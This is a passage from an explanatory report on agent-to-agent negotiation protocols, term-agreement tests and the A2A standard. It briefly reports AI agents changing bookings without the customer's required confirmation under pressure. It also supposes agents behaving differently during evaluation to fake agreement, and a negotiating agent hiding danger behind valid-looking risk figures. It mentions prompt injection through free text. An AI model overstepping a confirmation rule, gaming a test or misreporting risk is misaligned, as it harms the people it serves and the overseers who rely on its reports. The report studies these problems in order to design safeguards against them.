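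Ontologies take a lot of work because experts have to write them, everyone has to adopt the same version, and someone has to update them. They also define words with other words, so if "high-risk" means "with severe weather expected", H and D can still disagree about what counts as "severe".

Fleming and colleagues suggest a lighter method. Before discussing anything else, two agents compare lists of the schemas they support and agree on one version. A schema lists the fields a request must contain and the values they may take. If a travel agent receives a request for a flight to New York, the schema shows that the request needs an airport code and that New York has several airports, so the agent asks which one.

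In tests on questions with more than one reading, Claude Sonnet answered 35% correctly when it had to guess, 44% when it could ask for clarification, and 52% with the schema method. On ambiguous flight bookings, the figures were 0%, 67% and 72%. Removing the list of possible readings eliminated almost all of the gain on the questions but none of it on the bookings. A missing airline is easy to notice without such a list, but spotting that a question has two readings requires knowing what they are.

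In these tests, a program answered every request for clarification correctly, but D might give whichever answer suited the data centre. A schema also can't help if H and D both accept "high" as a value for risk but apply it to different nights.

### Testing whether two agents agree on a term

In a February 2026 proposal, Schoenegger and colleagues test how agents apply a term instead of asking them to define it. They take the idea from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who defined a sentence's "stimulus meaning" as the situations in which a speaker would agree or disagree with it.

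The two agents receive the same sample of cases. For each case, each agent says that the term applies, that it doesn't, or that it has no verdict. A program counts the cases in which both agents gave a definite verdict, k, and how many of those cases had contradictory verdicts, c. A public ledger records the answers so that others can repeat the calculation.

The observed rate of contradiction, p = c/k, could be low by luck. The program therefore calculates an upper limit for the true rate, known as the Wilson bound:

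u = [p + z²/2k + z√(p(1 − p)/k + z²/4k²)] / (1 + z²/k)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.645. The term passes if u is no higher than a chosen threshold, such as 5%. Coverage, which is k divided by the number of cases in which at least one agent gave a definite verdict, must also meet a minimum. The agents then use only passing terms in decisions that matter to both.

Suppose H and D judge whether each of 200 past nights was high-risk. At least one of them gives a definite verdict on 180 nights, and both do on 160 of those, so coverage is 89%. If they contradict each other on three nights, u is 4.6% and the term passes, but a fourth contradiction raises u to 5.5% and the term fails. Even with no contradictions, they need 52 nights on which both give a definite verdict to pass at a 5% threshold, and about 2,700 to pass at 0.1%.

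Schoenegger and colleagues state that a term passes wrongly at most 5% of the time, but the Wilson bound they use is an approximation. If two agents really contradict each other in just over 5% of cases, they have about a 7% chance of getting through 52 cases without a contradiction. An exact calculation requires 59 cases, only seven more.

They first tried the method on simulated agents with six colour terms, adding some random errors to the verdicts.

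| Simulated agents | Contradictions using all terms | Contradictions using passed terms | Average number of terms passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meanings | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
| Some meanings differ | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
| Random meanings | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |

When the agents had random meanings, no term passed in 95 of 100 runs, which is the right result. But even agents with the same meanings lost about two of their six terms. A good term can fail because too few cases give it a definite verdict.

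Meanings can also change when a developer updates a model. In another simulation, one agent's use of a term drifted after the test, and contradictions rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. Retesting on new cases removed the term and brought the rate back to about 2%. To restore a removed term, one agent can adopt the other's meaning and repeat the test. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest adopting the meaning used by the agent that has given more definite verdicts on the term. In a negotiation, this would give D a reason to issue as many definite verdicts as possible.

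In a small trial with language models, the researchers trained two copies of a 3-billion-parameter model to moderate online content differently, then tested six terms. Only "benign" and "sensitive" passed. The four that failed included "harmful" and "escalate", which a moderator can hardly work without. Restricting the models to the two terms that passed cut contradictions from 5.3% to 2.6%, but this comparison used only 50 new cases, so the lower figure represents a few contradictions at most.

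A pass is also weak evidence of agreement on cases unlike those in the sample. If the 200 nights include no storms, H and D may pass and still disagree about storms. Missing verdicts also weaken the test, because a night that D calls high-risk and H declines to judge doesn't count as a contradiction. In the simulations, the minimum coverage was only 10%, so two agents could pass while avoiding most of the difficult cases.

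The method assumes honest answers. Schoenegger and colleagues think current systems probably can't fake agreement in the test and exploit the difference later. But they also say that one cause of the problem they want to solve is that agents behave differently during evaluation. D would have an obvious motive to fake agreement, so H should choose some of the test cases itself and keep testing after the deal begins.

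They acknowledge that the method certifies single terms, not the expressions built from them. Two agents may agree on "high" and on "risk" but disagree on "high-risk". H and D might agree on which repairs are brief and which events are interruptions, while the hospital takes "brief interruption" to mean ten seconds and the data centre takes it to mean five minutes. The agents could test each whole phrase as a single term, but the number of test cases grows quickly. Twenty adjectives and 50 nouns need at least 3,640 test cases, at 52 per term, and the thousand phrases they form need 52,000.

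Some combinations of words don't need a separate test. Suppose H and D decide whether a night is "stormy and cold" by judging the two words separately and requiring both. They can disagree about the combination only if they disagree about at least one of the words. If each word has a contradiction rate of at most 5%, the combination's rate is at most 10% by the union bound, provided both agents always give a definite verdict on both words. The same bound holds for "or", and "not" adds no new disagreement. This reasoning doesn't apply to "high-risk" or "brief interruption", because what counts as high or brief depends on the word that follows.

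H and D need written definitions for those phrases. They could define a brief interruption as one of less than ten seconds, and a high-risk night as one for which the grid operator has issued a warning by 5 p.m. The agents can then check these phrases against a clock or a public notice, and save the testing for words that need judgement.

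## Specifying who may say what, and when

Even with every term defined, H and D can disagree about which offer an answer refers to. Suppose D offers 80E at 4 p.m. By 5 p.m. it has heard nothing, so it sends 60N, which the hospital should prefer. H has just accepted 80E, and the two messages cross. D receives "accept" after sending 60N and takes it as a yes to 60N. H has already closed the negotiation and ignores the new offer. The hospital now expects 80% of the battery, and the data centre expects 40%.

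H could quote the label of the offer it is accepting, as FIPA's format allows. D would then know that H meant 80E, but D had meant 60N to replace that offer. Someone has to decide beforehand whether a new offer cancels an earlier one.

Designers check a protocol for safety and liveness. Safety means no permitted sequence of messages leads to conflicting outcomes, such as 80E for one side and 60N for the other. Liveness means the exchange can always reach an end. A protocol that forbids every message is safe, but the exchange can never finish. Letting either side announce a deal at any time makes the protocol live, but the two sides could then announce different deals.

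H and D each acted sensibly on the messages they had seen, but they had to make compatible choices without either knowing what the other was choosing. Chopra, Christie and Singh (2019) call this problem a nonlocal choice in *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems*. Protocol languages differ mainly in how they deal with it.

### Taking turns

The simplest remedy is to let only one party send at a time. An alternating-offers protocol does this with a state machine, which lists the possible situations and the messages that lead from one to another.

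| State | Permitted messages | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | D proposes | H to answer |
| H to answer | H accepts, proposes or quits | Deal, D to answer, or no deal |
| D to answer | D accepts, proposes or quits | Deal, H to answer, or no deal |

Each agent keeps its own copy of the machine. Once D has proposed 80E, it can't send 60N until H replies, so the two messages can't cross.

A program can check such a machine for dead ends. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a software library that rejects any machine with an unreachable state or a state from which the parties can't reach an end. The machine above passes, but H and D could still exchange proposals forever, so the designer should also limit the number of rounds.

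Taking turns prevents D from improving or withdrawing its offer while H is thinking. It also leaves D stuck if H's software crashes. A 6 p.m. deadline would free D, but if H accepts at 5:59 and the message arrives at 6:01, H believes they have agreed on 80E and D believes there is no deal. The protocol has to specify whether the acceptance must be sent or must arrive by the deadline. If it must arrive, H needs a confirmation before relying on the deal. Where messages can get lost, no number of confirmations makes both sides certain, because whoever sends the last one doesn't know whether it arrived. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem.

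The graphical language HAPN lets designers of larger protocols put one state machine inside another. But it assumes that sender and receiver see each message at the same moment, so designers themselves have to find and fix cases where messages cross in transit.

### Announcing a task and taking bids

Taking turns is slow when several data centres want the battery. The contract net protocol, which Reid Smith published in 1980, suits this case better. A manager announces a task, contractors bid for it, and the manager awards it to one of them. *Interaction-Centric Coordination* (Nardin, 2023) describes the protocol as a way for agents to solve a problem by sharing out its parts.

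H could announce at 4 p.m. that it will take bids for the battery's spare capacity until 5 p.m. D bids 80E, other data centres also bid, and H then tells everyone who won. If each data centre may bid only once, D can't follow 80E with 60N, so it can't misread the award.

The drawback is that D can't improve its bid when it hears nothing, and H can't make a counter-offer without starting a new round. D also has to keep its evening free until H decides. If it bids for two batteries in the hope of getting one, it may win both.

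### One script for everyone

State machines become hard to write by hand when a protocol has many parties and branches. With multiparty session types, the designer writes one global script, and a program works out each party's part. *On the Impact of the Communication Model on Realisability* (2025) explains that this can ensure communication safety and freedom from deadlock, in which agents wait for each other forever. The guarantee depends on whether the agents will keep to the global script when each follows only its own part.

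In Scribble, a language based on session types, the core of the battery exchange looks like this:

```
Offer(deal) from D to H;
choice at H {
  Accept() from H to D;
} or {
  Reject() from H to D;
}
```

D's part is to send an offer and wait for either answer. H's part is to wait for the offer and then send one of the answers. A type checker can compare each agent's code with its part before the agents start.

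"Choice at H" means that H decides. If the designer adds a branch in which D withdraws the offer, the choice no longer belongs to H alone. Scribble then rejects the script, so the designer learns before running the protocol that D's withdrawal could cross with H's decision.

Scribble also rejects some harmless crossings. In an example from Chopra and colleagues, after a buyer requests an item, the buyer may pay and the seller may ship in either order. The payment and the shipment can safely cross, but Scribble can't express a protocol that allows either order. It also checks the type of value in a message, not the value itself. If deals are pieces of text, an acceptance that named 60N in answer to an offer of 80E would pass the check.

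Scribble assumes that messages from one party to another arrive in the order sent. With three parties, messages from different senders can still arrive out of order. For example, a buyer may accept an offer and then tell a bank to pay, and the bank's transfer may reach the seller before the acceptance does. Scribble hides the transfer from the seller until the acceptance arrives, even if the seller would rather act on it at once.

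More recent versions of session types allow some reordering. *Specification-Guided Synthesis of Deadlock-Free Communication Protocol Refinements with Large Language Models* (Li, Hou and Yoshida, 2026) gives the example of a program that collects updates from two clients and can safely take them in either order. But no algorithm can decide in every case whether one protocol can safely replace another in this way.

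Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, avoid rejecting scripts by assigning each choice to one agent and adding messages that tell the others what it chose. Suppose agent A tosses a coin until it lands tails, and agent B has to take one step for each toss. B can't see the coin, so A must tell B each time whether to continue. Bollig and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that agents following their scripts never deadlock, even when a language model writes the script during the task. Still, D could withdraw its offer only where the script gave it that choice.

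### Rules about information

Singh introduced BSPL, the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language, in 2011. A protocol designer using BSPL specifies what an agent must know before it sends each message and what new information the message creates, instead of writing a script. *Kiko* (2023), which describes a way of programming agents to use BSPL, calls these dependencies information causality. BSPL also requires information integrity: messages in the same negotiation can't contain conflicting values.

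Here is the battery exchange in BSPL, with a message for withdrawing an offer.

```
Battery-Offer {
  roles D, H
  parameters out ID key, out deal, out outcome

  D -> H: Offer[out ID key, out deal]
  H -> D: Accept[in ID key, in deal, out outcome]
  H -> D: Reject[in ID key, in deal, out outcome]
  D -> H: Withdraw[in ID key, in deal, out outcome]
}
```

| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Battery-Offer | The protocol's name |
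| roles | The two parties |
| parameters | The negotiation is complete when all three items have values; each ID identifies a separate negotiation |
| Offer | D creates an ID and a deal, such as 1 and 80E |
| Accept | H must know the ID and the deal, and sets the outcome to "accepted" |
| Reject | H must know the same two values, and sets the outcome to "rejected" |
| Withdraw | D must know the same two values, and sets the outcome to "withdrawn" |

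An agent may send a message only if it knows all the "in" values and none of the "out" values. H therefore can't accept an offer it hasn't received. It also can't both accept and reject, because sending either message gives the outcome a value, which blocks the other. The order of the lines makes no difference.

The ID removes D's original misunderstanding. D's offer of 60N needs a new ID, so an acceptance with ID 1 can only mean 80E. But the line for withdrawing offers makes the protocol unsafe. A checker finds the problem by working through the orders in which the agents could send and receive messages, including this one:

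| Event | Outcome, as D knows it | Outcome, as H knows it | Messages now permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | None | D: Offer |
| D sends Offer | None | None | D: Withdraw |
| H receives Offer | None | None | H: Accept or Reject; D: Withdraw |
| H sends Accept | None | Accepted | D: Withdraw |
| D sends Withdraw | Withdrawn | Accepted | None |

D was allowed to withdraw because H's acceptance hadn't reached it yet. The same negotiation now has two outcomes, which violates integrity.

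### Deciding who has the say

Singh, Christie and Chopra (2024), in *Langshaw*, present a higher-level language that a program translates into BSPL. They named it after J. L. Austin's middle name, because it is based on his idea that saying something can make it so. In Langshaw, the designer can repair the battery protocol by ranking the two parties' authority over the outcome:

```
sayso
  H > D: outcome
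```

If H and D try to set the outcome at the same time, H's attempt succeeds and D's has no effect. Real messages take time to arrive, so the translation into BSPL replaces this priority rule with delegation. H either sets the outcome itself or sends D a message handing over the decision. D can't withdraw until it receives that message, so only one of them can set the outcome.

The opposite ranking, D > H, is also safe, but H can't accept until D hands over the decision, so until then D's offer is only an invitation to talk. With H > D, the offer is firm as soon as D sends it. An English court faced a similar choice in *Byrne v Van Tienhoven* (1880). A seller in Cardiff had posted a letter withdrawing an offer of tinplate, but the buyer in New York accepted before the letter arrived. The judge held that the withdrawal took effect only on arrival, so the sale stood.

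The repaired protocol is live, because H can always end it by accepting or rejecting. But the checker assumes that an agent with a permitted move eventually makes one. H might not, so D still needs a deadline and a rule for whose clock measures it.

D could also get into trouble by offering 60N while 80E is still open. H could accept both, because BSPL treats offers with different IDs as separate negotiations. The designer can prevent this by using the date as the ID, which allows only one negotiation a night, and by adding lines to the protocol for a further offer that D may make only after a rejection.

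Conflicts are harder to spot with more parties. In the main example from Singh and colleagues, a buyer accepts or rejects a seller's quote, and after an acceptance the seller instructs a shipper to deliver. Langshaw's "nono" lines list pairs of actions that can't both happen. One line rules out accepting and rejecting the same quote, and another rules out rejecting and delivering. If the designer leaves out the first line, the buyer can accept, let the seller instruct the shipper, and then reject just as the shipper delivers. The checker finds this conflict, and restoring the missing line fixes it. The checker avoids trying every possible order of actions by grouping those that can't interfere with each other. On a laptop, it tested liveness for each of 13 small protocols in under a second.

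BSPL gives agents more freedom than the other methods. The payment and the shipment in the earlier example may cross in transit, because they create different values, and the network doesn't have to deliver messages in order. But people have to work out the order of events from the "in" and "out" labels, which is harder than reading a script. Chopra and colleagues found that BSPL handled all their test cases and that the other languages failed several. Singh, a co-author, designed BSPL, so the choice of cases may favour it.

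Langshaw is easier to write, but it relies on extra messages that hand over decisions for its safety. *Strabo* (2026) uses it to model the checkout step of UCP, an industry protocol for online shopping, and adds a bridge so the resulting agents can work with existing ones.

### Joining, leaving and withdrawing

The methods also differ in how easily the parties can change during a negotiation.

| Method | Joining | Leaving | Withdrawing an offer |
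|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating offers | Not after the start | On one's own turn | Not while the other side is considering it |
| Contract net | By bidding before the deadline | At any time before bidding | Not between the bid and the award |
| Session types | Only in a role the script provides | Only where the script allows it | Only where the script gives that party the choice |
| BSPL and Langshaw | With an extension, when a message names the new party | By sending nothing more, though others may need values from that party | Safe if one party has the final say |

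A designer can relax most of these limits by adding messages to the protocol, but has to check the protocol again each time. For example, if bidders in a contract net may withdraw before the award, the manager can award the contract to a bidder whose withdrawal is still in transit.

*Pippi* (2022) describes the BSPL extension that lets a party join a protocol partway through. In its example, one person proposes marriage to another and, once the proposal is accepted, picks a judge by sending a message to schedule the wedding. The judge has no part in the protocol before then. *CoMPSeT* (2025) mentions an extension of session types that lets a party delegate its part to someone else.

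### Using two protocols together

Many agents need to follow more than one protocol at a time. Chopra and colleagues describe a seller who quotes prices to a buyer while asking a supplier about new products. In most of the languages they compare, a protocol is a complete list of the messages an agent may send or receive, so the seller breaks each protocol by following the other. Merging the two doesn't always help. In one language similar to Scribble, the merged protocol fails the check because either the buyer or the seller could send the first message. BSPL lets the seller mix the two conversations freely, since each message depends only on the information it uses.

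Two safe protocols can become unsafe when they draw on the same resource. Suppose the hospital has signed nothing yet and uses H to negotiate for the battery and another agent, K, to negotiate for the cooling. At five o'clock both check the hospital's register and see that its whole risk limit of 0.0010 is free. H accepts 40N while K accepts the cooling. Both negotiations end properly, but the two deals together exceed the limit.

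Checking each protocol separately can't reveal this problem, because neither protocol mentions the remaining risk. The designer has to include that value in both protocols and check them together. The hospital can then give one agent authority over it, or divide the limit beforehand, with 0.0008 for H and 0.0002 for K. With this division, H could accept 80E but not 40N, even if K's negotiation failed and left K's share unused.

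Sikaroudi's library divides computing budgets in a similar way. When an agent hands work to another, it gives up part of its own budget, so the two can't both spend it. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own budget by handing over work. The library also checks extensions to a protocol. For example, it rejects a refund agent with a new "instant refund" action that skips the identity check and human approval in the original.

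### Language models as authors of protocols

Language models can write some formal rules well. In *LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation*, Kouvaras, Mantenoglou and Artikis (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Claude Sonnet model to translate English descriptions into the event calculus, a logic for working out how events change what is true over time. The tasks included a protocol for buying digital goods, a voting procedure and a formal debate. The researchers ran the models' rules and compared the results with those from rules written by experts.

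Claude's rules gave exactly the right results for the purchases and the voting, and GPT-5's did for the debate. The experts' rules for the purchases and the voting were already public, so the models may have seen them in training, but the researchers had kept the debate rules private. The descriptions also spelled out every condition, so the models only had to translate a design into rules.

Some of the mistakes would matter in a contract. In the debate, a concession was supposed to take effect if it was unobjectionable or if nobody objected, but Claude sometimes wrote "and" instead of "or". In the voting procedure, Gemini left out the rule that clears old votes, so those votes could count again in the next round. Rules with mistakes like these can pass a check for safety and liveness but differ from what the designer meant.

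Li and colleagues trained small models to write variations on session types. A program discarded invalid text as the models produced it and checked each finished variation. Between 95.6% and 99.5% of the results were valid, depending on the model. Leading general-purpose models could also write valid variations, but for fewer of the protocols. Neither study tested BSPL or Langshaw.

### Language models as parties to a protocol

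A type checker can't examine a language model in advance as it would an ordinary program, so the usual alternative is to put the rules in the model's instructions. In *FASTRIC*, Jin (2025) tested this with a three-state machine for tutoring a young child in arithmetic, written at four levels of detail. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 1.00, meaning it followed the machine perfectly, at all but the least detailed level. ChatGPT-5 reached 0.90 at the second most detailed level but fell to 0.39 at the most detailed one, so spelling out every step can make a model less reliable.

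Unlike the simulated child with the tutor, a negotiating opponent often has a reason to make an agent break the rules. Sikaroudi tested customer-service agents for an airline whose policy required an explicit "yes" before any change to a booking. The agents followed the rule when customers cooperated. In a harder version, simulated customers at first refused to say yes and wrote, "I already told you what I want, just do it and stop asking."

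| Model | Runs with an unconfirmed change, rule in instructions only | Runs with an unconfirmed change, rule enforced by software | Tasks completed, instructions only | Tasks completed, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 29 of 128 | 0 of 128 | 112 | 105 |
| gpt-4.1 | 13 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 20 | 22 |

The software enforced the rule by hiding the tools for changing bookings until the customer had said yes. The zeros were guaranteed because the software and the test used the same definition of a yes. The rate at which the other agents broke the rule is more informative, as is the finding that enforcement made no statistically significant difference to the number of tasks completed. Stronger models might break the rule less often under the same pressure, but Sikaroudi didn't test any under these conditions.

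Checking only the final result would have missed most of the violations. In the first set of Haiku runs, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still got full marks, because the booking ended up as the customer wanted. In a negotiation, H could likewise reach a good deal after accepting something without permission.

H's designer can use the same method by splitting the agent in two, as Chopra and colleagues recommend for agents in general. The language model decides what H wants to send, and an ordinary program checks each message against the protocol and H's own record of the conversation before sending it. The program also needs an exact test for each step. Sikaroudi's software looked for words such as "yes", so it would have treated "yes, but not that one" as a yes. Requiring every Accept message to contain the offer's ID and the deal prevents this error.

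## Running a negotiation over today's agent protocols

A builder who has designed a protocol for H and D still has to send their messages between the two organisations' computers. In late 2026, there are two established open standards to start from. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects a language model to tools and data, so H could use it to read the battery's meter or run the engineers' risk calculations. Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to each other, so H and D would use it to exchange offers.

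MCP is less suitable for bargaining than A2A. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* explains that the July 2026 version is stateless, so a server no longer keeps a session open between requests. This helps companies spread requests over many servers, but a negotiation needs a record of whose turn it is and which offers are open. A2A can keep that record in a task.

### Agent cards, tasks and states

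Ghumare's *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1* lists four kinds of object in A2A: agent cards, tasks, messages and artifacts (the outputs of tasks). A2A's designers assumed that an agent can't see another agent's tools, memory or plans. This suits H and D, because each has limits to hide.

An agent card is a JSON file that an agent's owner publishes at a fixed place on its website. H's card would include these fields.

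| Field | Contents of H's card |
|---|---|
| name, description, provider | H, which negotiates use of the shared battery for the hospital |
| supportedInterfaces | Where to send messages, by which transport and in which version of A2A, in order of preference |
| capabilities | Optional features, such as live updates and extensions |
| securitySchemes | How D must prove its identity |
| skills | "Negotiate one night's use of the battery", with a sample request |

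D's software reads the card, picks the first interface it can use and sends a message. H can answer directly or open a task. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) lists the eight states a task can be in. In the battery case, they could have these meanings.

| State | Meaning for H and D |
|---|---|
| Submitted | H has received D's request |
| Working | H is considering an offer |
| Input required | H has replied and it is D's turn |
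| Authorisation required | D must supply credentials before H continues |
| Completed | The talks have ended, and an artifact contains any deal |
| Failed | An error has ended the talks |
| Canceled | D has called off the talks |
| Rejected | H has declined to negotiate |

These states resemble the alternating-offers machine in the previous section, but they don't enforce turns. Only the last four close a task to further messages. D could therefore send 60N while H is still working on 80E, and H's acceptance could cross the new offer in transit, as before.

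### Who runs A2A and who uses it

Google announced A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, that June. Version 1.0 followed in March 2026. According to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), the project has since joined the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation directs and which also hosts MCP. In November the stable version was 1.0.1, and 1.1 was close to release. Ghumare warns that almost everything in guides from 2025, including his own, is now wrong in its details.

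According to the same announcement, more than 150 organisations support A2A, and the cloud platforms of Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built-in support for it. But Dougherty (2026) writes in *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)* that usage remains low and that even advanced multi-agent systems still run on a single machine. In September 2026, *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, a count by the directory APIs.io, listed 421 providers with agent cards, of which only 258 followed the 1.0 specification.

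Those who do use A2A may have nothing to bargain over. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* describes how the data company Eon connected specialist agents within its own assistant. Eon's engineers would choose A2A again, although it didn't carry the identity of the person asking or enough information for someone else to check an answer. The agents all serve the same company, so they have no reason to mislead each other.

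Builders will also come across other proposals, three of which can go by the initials ACP. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A in August 2025, and Yuan and colleagues list another protocol of the same name by AgentUnion. The third, the Agent Client Protocol, connects code editors to coding agents. Its second version is in preview, according to Agent Client Protocol's *ACP v2 is available in Preview*. *A Baseline Assessment for the Agentic Web Technology Stack* (2026) mentions ANP, which one adoption plan recommends for decentralised marketplaces of agents. The Linux Foundation has taken on the Agent Name Service, which is meant to help agents find each other and verify identities.

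### What the standards leave to the model

In their comparison of 18 protocols, Yuan and colleagues separate communication, syntax and semantics. We can apply these layers to D's offer of 80E.

The communication layer delivers the offer to H and handles encryption, message order and recovery from lost connections. Yuan and colleagues describe a default delivery guarantee of "at least once", so H may receive the same offer twice. An ID on each offer lets H recognize and ignore the duplicate.

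The syntactic layer gives the offer a structure that H's software can read, such as a field for the deal and a number for the risk. The standards mostly leave semantics, or whether H and D understand the offer in the same way, to the language models and their prompts. Under A2A, H can ask for clarification by setting the task to "input required", but H's model first has to detect that something may be unclear.

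KQML and FIPA's language covered several functions that A2A either lacks or covers only in part.

| Function in the older languages | Nearest equivalent in A2A |
|---|---|
| Message types such as "propose" | A role, which shows only whether the client or the remote agent sent the message |
| A stated meaning for each type | None |
| A label for the conversation | IDs for the task and for the wider context |
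| The name of the vocabulary in use | None, unless an extension adds one |
| A named protocol with rules on turns | Task states, which don't enforce turns |
| A time by which to reply | None |
| Facilitators that match requests to agents | Agent cards, but no standard directory |

A2A has no message types, so "I accept 80E" and "Would you accept 80E?" have the same form. The receiving model has to infer which one commits the sender.

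### Adding rules for negotiation

A2A's extensions let a builder fill these gaps without changing the standard. Google's *A2A Extensions* gives the example of Twilio, a communications company whose agents publish how quickly they respond so that others can choose a fast one. The A2A Project's documentation describes a stricter kind, the profile extension, which can require every message to follow a given schema. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) lists four official example extensions, none of which is for bargaining.

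Albayaydh and Zhao propose a profile of this kind for alternating offers. An offer must contain the task's ID, a turn number, the share of each issue that the sender wants and a deadline. An acceptance must identify the offer it accepts, and a party that walks away must give a reason code. The profile also has four invariants, which are rules that must hold from one message to the next:

- Each offer's turn number is one higher than that of the previous message.
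- On each issue, the shares in the two agents' latest proposals add up to no more than 1.
- An agent that makes an offer worse for itself two turns in a row must state a reason.
- The deadline never changes.

The second rule is probably a mistake. If H asks for 80% of the battery and D asks for 60%, the total is 140%, so the rule, taken literally, blocks D's offer simply because the two disagree. The intended rule may be that the shares within one proposal can't exceed the whole. The third rule is meant to catch confused agents, but repeated concessions are normal in bargaining. H conceded three times in a row under Zeuthen's strategy, so the rule would have required it to explain itself. Designers should test invariants on some ordinary negotiations before letting a program enforce them.

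A program between the two agents checks each message. If a message breaks a firm rule, the program returns it to the sender with an error and sets the task to "input required". If a message is valid but suspicious, such as an offer worse for its sender than the last one, the program forwards it with a note. It also logs every message and decision.

A second profile covers sealed-bid auctions. Each bidder sends the auctioneer a bid and a hash, and later reveals the information needed to check the hash, which exposes any change to the bid. The auctioneer still sees every bid before the close and could invent one just below the highest to raise the price, so bidders need a trustworthy auctioneer even when the hashes match.

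### What the experiments found

Albayaydh and Zhao tested the bargaining profile with two of Meta's Llama models, each negotiating against itself. The agents divided two issues of 100 units each. In the basic version, one agent valued the first issue at 2 points a unit and the second at 1, and the other had the reverse. The best deal gives each agent all of the issue it values more, for a total of 400 points. Splitting both issues equally yields 300, or 75% of the maximum. The agents negotiated 30 times under each condition.

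| Model | Condition | Deals | Share of maximum value in deals | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free prose | 27 of 30 | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed format | 30 of 30 | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed format with checks | 30 of 30 | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free prose | 28 of 30 | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed format | 30 of 30 | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
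| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed format with checks | 30 of 30 | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

The format helped Scout find better deals. The smaller model did about as well as an equal split would have, with or without the format. Adding checks barely changed either model's average. Albayaydh and Zhao put more weight on the drop in variation after the checks were added, but for Scout the drop is small enough to be chance. For the smaller model, the format had increased the variation before the checks reduced it.

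Of the smaller model's three failures in free prose, two were real agreements that the software missed, one of them because the agent wrote "ACCEPT" on the same line as the terms instead of on its own line. In the third, an agent made a counter-offer and accepted it in the same message. A format with one type per message removes both problems.

In the auction test, the three bidders valued the item at 40, 65 and 90, and the winner paid the second-highest bid, a rule that makes bidding your true value the best strategy. The bidder with the highest valuation won all 30 auctions with each model. In that role, Scout always bid exactly 90, but the smaller model did so only once, bidding anywhere from 75 to 100. This made no difference here, because any bid above 65 wins at the same price. But against a rival bidding 80, a bid of 75 would have lost an item worth 90 to the bidder.

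Neither test paired two different models, and both Llama models were well behind the leading models by August 2026. In the paper's sample code, only the first agent's messages go through the checker. If the trials used the same code, the second agent was free to break the rules. A third test, with three agents dividing five tasks, produced one agreement in 24 attempts and no usable comparison.

### The battery offer in an A2A message

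H and D need a different profile because their deals are labels such as 80E instead of shares of each issue. They also need a clock time for the deadline and a field for risk, which Albayaydh and Zhao's profile lacks. The cooling contract leaves only 0.0008 of the hospital's risk limit for the battery deal.

Suppose D has opened a task with H, and H has replied that it will consider offers. D could then send this message, with the IDs and times simplified:

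```
{
  "messageId": "m-5",
  "taskId": "battery-17",
  "role": "ROLE_USER",
  "extensions": ["urn:battery-offers:1"],
  "parts": [{
    "data": {
      "type": "offer",
      "offerId": "offer-3",
      "turn": 3,
      "deal": "80E",
      "acceptBy": "18:00",
      "risk": {
        "event": "ward_without_power_over_10s",
        "period": "19:00-07:00",
        "maxProbability": 0.0008,
        "model": "grid-model-4"
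      }
    }
  }]
}
```

A2A defines the outer fields. "ROLE_USER" marks D as the client, and "extensions" names the profile that H needs to interpret the offer. That profile defines everything inside "data". The "risk" field contains the four parts of a risk bound.

Now suppose D offers 40N instead, with a maximum probability of 0.0009. The message has every required field and each value is of the right type, so a check of its structure alone would pass it. The profile has a further rule that the probability may not exceed what remains of the hospital's limit. The checker stops the message and returns this to D:

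```
{
  "state": "TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED",
  "error": "risk_above_limit",
  "field": "risk.maxProbability",
  "received": 0.0009,
  "turn": 3
}
```

H never receives the offer, and it is still D's turn. The reply leaves out the limit in case the hospital wants to keep it private, but D could find it by trying one number after another. The profile should therefore cap the number of invalid offers.

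H and D also have to decide who runs the checker. An outside company would see every offer and could hold back an acceptance until after 6 p.m. To avoid this, H and D can each run a copy that checks incoming messages against the same rules. An auction still needs someone to keep the bids sealed.

### Valid messages that mislead

D could get 40N past the checker by writing 0.0008 instead of 0.0009. A checker with the engineers' table of risks can look up 40N and catch this lie. But the table's figures hold only if night jobs finish on time. If D knows that these jobs often overrun, it can fill in every field according to the rules and still hide the danger.

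Albayaydh and Zhao acknowledge that their checker can't detect manipulation that stays within the schema. Free text beside the structured data in an A2A message increases the risk, because it can carry a prompt injection. A profile can forbid free text in binding messages. If H and D also want to exchange free text, H still needs a separate program that checks every acceptance before it goes out.

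### Is a thin standard enough?

One view is that a standard only has to deliver messages, because capable models can settle the rest between themselves. The older languages were rigid, which supports this view, and today's models can ask questions and write their own formats, as in Agora. There may also be little demand for a negotiation standard yet. If most agents still work alongside others on one machine, as Dougherty reports, a committee drafting one would have to guess what its users need.

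Albayaydh and Zhao take the opposite view, arguing that if the standards contain no rules on bargaining, whatever agents happen to do will become normal practice. A company could then change the outcome of its negotiations by replacing the model behind its agent, and nothing at the protocol level would show it. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026), a reference model for companies' agents, relies on A2A to carry negotiation and conflict resolution but notes that the specification defines neither, so anyone who builds on the reference model has to supply the rules.

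Better models will reduce misunderstandings, but some problems come from missing shared rules rather than poor reasoning. Before their messages cross, for example, H and D need to know whether a new offer cancels the last one. If each pair of companies settles such rules privately, every pairing will again need the custom work that A2A was meant to end.

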